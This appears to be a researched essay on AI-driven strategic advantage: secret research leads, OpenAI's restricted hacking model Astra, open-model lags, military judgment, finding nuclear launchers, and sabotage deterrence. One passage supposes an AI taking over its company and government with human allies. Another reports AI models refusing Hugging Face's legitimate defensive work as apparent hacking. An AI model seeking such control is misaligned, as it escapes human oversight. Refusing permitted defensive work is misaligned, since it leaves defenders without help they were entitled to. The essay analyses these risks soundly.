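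The leading project could use everything that others publish and keep its own discoveries secret, so it wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because people would still be doing most of the spying. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb.

Christiano objected that a project can't get far alone because it needs chips, energy, data and other companies' private inventions. It has to offer something valuable in return, so projects that trade would outgrow those that keep their inventions to themselves. Another reader pointed out that a company can sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI developers do the same when they charge for access to a closed model. Secrecy would therefore slow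 a project's growth less than Christiano's objection suggests, though open models still catch up within months.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake in his argument. He had treated a lead in time and a lead in ideas as the same thing. Suppose the world normally produces 100 important ideas a year, so a 30-year lead equals 3,000 ideas. If progress becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead also equals 3,000 ideas. But a project that was three years ahead before the acceleration has a lead of only 300. To stay three years ahead, it must increase its stock of secret ideas tenfold while everyone else is speeding up too.

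He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project relies on its own secret ideas, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and because the cars are moving faster, the second is much less than three seconds behind.

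The correction makes a decisive lead less likely but still possible. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company with 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough to gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. In the discussion under Katja Grace's guide, he suggested that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing everyone else's. In that case, the firm's government would soon take over its lead.

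Kokotajlo imagines the reverse, in which the company gains control of the government through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AI has taken over the company. A reader of Grace's guide pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an American empire with a few hundred men. Others replied that smallpox and many local allies helped the conquerors. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them following its advice. But the Spanish conquests are weaker evidence about AI than they seem, because the Aztecs and Incas had never met anything like the invaders, while a modern government would probably have AI systems only slightly worse than the attacker's.

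Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to leave power divided among many actors. Commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems, and competitors would have time to produce alternatives. They think this would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term, and make the world less vulnerable to one system's failure. The small gaps between developers in 2026 fit their expectation better than they fit Kokotajlo's original argument, but this evidence would be weaker if a developer had an unreleased system far ahead of the rest.

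### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

A developer can prolong its lead by restricting who may use a capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to sell the model widely but to reserve its most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers.

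*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group with access to these features includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Other approved customers get a version for common defensive tasks, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had already restricted access to its Mythos model, which was available to only around 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026).

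OpenAI describes the limits as a safety measure, and it also hopes to earn a lot of money from selling cyber defence. The limits let a private company decide which governments and firms can find the flaws in everybody else's software. OpenAI announced no comparable limits on forecasting, which suggests it sees hacking as the more immediate danger, though this may also reflect how easily others could build a forecaster.

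The restriction probably won't keep the capability scarce for long. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that lag holds, anyone could download a model like Astra by about April 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible, because half a year is a large gap when progress is this fast.

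Six months is still useful if defenders can repair their software in that time, but a repair can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, could read security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at about \$1,000 each. If Astra's testers found 1,000 flaws and published repairs a week before users received them, attackers with a much weaker open model would have a week to use whichever flaws they could understand. Early access therefore helps most when software makers can deliver repairs as they publish them.

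Tight limits can also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to use Anthropic's models in its defence, but they refused because the requests looked like hacking. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI admits that Astra may also refuse legitimate requests. The US government, at least, has so far paid less attention to open models than to closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a new voluntary White House review covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones.

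### Data and judgment in war

States can buy similar forecasters and still gain very different amounts from them. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that when prediction gets cheaper, good data and clear judgment about what to do with the result become more valuable, just as people would want more roads and petrol if cars became free. A summary from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action.

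By judgment they mean deciding what matters. Suppose an AI tells a commander that a building is 80% likely to be an enemy headquarters, and might otherwise be a hospital. If destroying a headquarters is worth $B$ and destroying a hospital does harm $H$, the commander should attack only if the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p>\frac{H}{B+H}.$$

If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90% and the commander should hold fire. If harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is 50% and the commander should attack. The forecast is the same in both cases, and better forecasting cannot determine how bad it is to hit a hospital. But with better forecasts, commanders with different values would disagree less often, because a probability of 99% would exceed both thresholds.

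The military also gets its data from opponents who want to mislead it. An army may have only a few examples of how a particular enemy attacks, whereas an online shop learns from millions of customers who have no reason to hide what they buy. The enemy can also use decoys, jam sensors or deliberately behave unusually. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect both data and judgment to become targets. In their abstract, quoted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they predict "significant uncertainty, organizational friction, and chronic controversy" rather than quick robotic wars and decisive shifts in military power.

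Their argument is about the AI of 2022, which mostly classified images and estimated probabilities. Newer systems can also propose plans, write orders and carry out long tasks, so they can do some of the work that used to require an officer's judgment. A government could even write down its values for an AI to apply, but someone would still have to choose those values, and ministers often disagree about them until a crisis forces them to decide. The argument is now less convincing as a claim that war will always need many human decision-makers, but it still explains well why two armies with the same AI may perform very differently.

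If it is right, cheap forecasting could widen the gap between states. A country with reliable statistics, good spies and ministers who can agree on their aims would gain a lot. A dictatorship whose officials send false reports to please the leader would get poor forecasts from the same software, unless the AI could detect the lies. This kind of advantage grows slowly and is hard to copy, because a rival would need much longer to build an honest civil service than to copy a model.

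### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

Better prediction could most upset the balance between states by revealing where their nuclear weapons are. This is prediction in the broad sense, which includes inferring present facts such as a missile launcher's location. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is undermining the two main ways states protect these weapons. More accurate missiles threaten silos hardened against attack, and better sensors threaten launchers and submarines that rely on concealment. AI can search far more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts can.

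Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 90% to 99% turns a hopeless attack into one that would probably succeed. A leader who would accept no more than a 1% risk of retaliation would still need a 99.98% chance for each launcher. The table assumes that the launchers' fates are independent. If one AI system searches for them all, it may find or miss every launcher for the same reason. At 90%, the attack could then have up to a 90% chance of destroying every launcher and a 10% chance of destroying none.

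The defender can build decoys, jam or blind satellites, or move its launchers more often. An attacker who can't tell 50 launchers from 150 decoys has to hit 200 targets. A launcher that drives at 60 kilometres an hour can get 20 kilometres away in the 20 minutes a missile might take to arrive, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. The attacker has to keep watching it or predict its route. AI could help the attacker do this, but it could also help the defender choose routes that are hard to predict.

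Some responses would make everyone less safe. A state that fears losing its weapons could plan to launch them as soon as it receives warning of an attack, or let junior officers launch without orders from the capital. Either policy would make the state harder to disarm by surprise, but would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy weapons and avoid reducing its own arsenal. Following this advice would give its rivals more reason to take such precautions.

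Other experts think a vulnerable arsenal may still be useful. According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists often argue that even a small chance of retaliation is a strong deterrent. An attacker also can't rehearse the whole strike. It could test the AI on its own launchers or use spies to check a few foreign ones, but it would have to attack to learn whether the system had found all 50. Better detection therefore seems more likely to make rivals nervous and start an arms race than to give anyone a decisive strategic advantage soon. It is still the clearest way a system that only predicts could provide such an advantage, if the attacker already had enough missiles.

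### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

A state that expects to fall behind may attack before its rival's lead becomes decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose basing deterrence on this threat, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then possibly with strikes on data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response.

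The threat of sabotage would work better if the decisive capability were human-level AI than if it were prediction. Human-level AI on a large scale needs data centres that satellites can see and missiles can hit. A forecasting scaffold could run in an ordinary office on a rented model. Rivals would struggle to find it, and destroying one copy would achieve little. Sabotage also works poorly against a capability that has already spread, since nobody can remove an open model from every computer that holds it.

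A rival also has to judge when to act. Suppose that another state's dominance would cost it $D$, and that sabotage would reliably stop the project at an expected cost of $c$, including the risk of war. It gains by attacking if the chance $p$ that the project would lead to dominance satisfies

$$p>\frac{c}{D}.$$

If losing its independence would be 20 times as bad for a state as the expected harm from sabotaging a rival AI project, the state should attack once the project's chance of leading to dominance exceeds 5%. With a threshold that low, most of the projects it attacked might never have led to dominance. A forecaster that could reliably distinguish a 2% risk from a 20% risk would prevent many unnecessary attacks. But people and AI systems have often underestimated AI progress, so a state that relied on their forecasts might also act too late.

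The developer can hide its progress or spread its work over many sites, and its rival may not know whether a new data centre is training a chatbot or a system that designs weapons. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, offers a way to reduce this uncertainty. As Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about AI research, so that neither has to race out of fear of what the other is doing. This openness would also make sabotage threats more precise, if the states kept such threats in reserve. But the leader would have to reveal some of the ideas that keep it ahead.

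### Forecasts for everyone

Governments and charities could reduce private forecasters' advantage by funding public forecasting tools. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* sketches three such tools. "Ambient superforecasting" would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine answers questions about the present. "Scenario planning on tap" would let people explore what might follow from a decision. The third would give everyone professional-quality political analysis based on public sources, which should make it easier to notice when powerful people are serving their own interests.

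Public forecasts could also prevent some conflicts. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects $70-10=60$ from fighting. No division gives both 60, so they may well fight. If both trusted a public forecast that gave each a 50% chance, each would expect only 40 from a war, and both would prefer any division that gave each between 40 and 60.

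Publishing a forecast only works if neither side thinks it has better information. A state with a secret weapon would ignore the forecast, and its opponent might suspect this. Publishing could also be dangerous. If the forecast gave one state a 95% chance of winning, that state might demand nearly everything, or attack a neighbour it had previously overestimated.

Somebody also has to decide which questions a public system should answer. Prediction markets favour questions that attract traders. A developer at FutureSearch has proposed a system that works more like a research institute. AIs would divide up a hard problem, check each other's findings and store the results for reuse. The developer thinks grants should pay for it, because a company would have reasons to favour some answers over others. Chatbots could pass the findings on to people who would never have looked for them, including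 leaders who don't want to hear them.

In a small trial, the developer's software turned twelve broad questions about AI strategy into narrower ones with checkable answers. For example, it narrowed a question about international controls on AI to whether, by the end of 2027, the United States and China will set up a joint group to verify safety commitments. Some of the narrower questions were insightful, but others had unrealistic dates. The trial shows that AI can help choose what to ask, but it provides no evidence that the forecasts are accurate because none had been tested.

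A reader with experience of scenario planning warned Forethought that automating it could remove most of its value. Officials often don't read the finished scenarios, but they learn a lot from spending a day with colleagues imagining what could go wrong. Many senior British civil servants are trained in such methods, and the reader fears that this training would look like an unnecessary expense once a computer could produce four scenarios on request. A ministry could keep the exercise and use the AI only afterwards, to look for possibilities the officials had missed. But the AI would then save them little time, and a rival that skipped the exercise would have its scenarios sooner.
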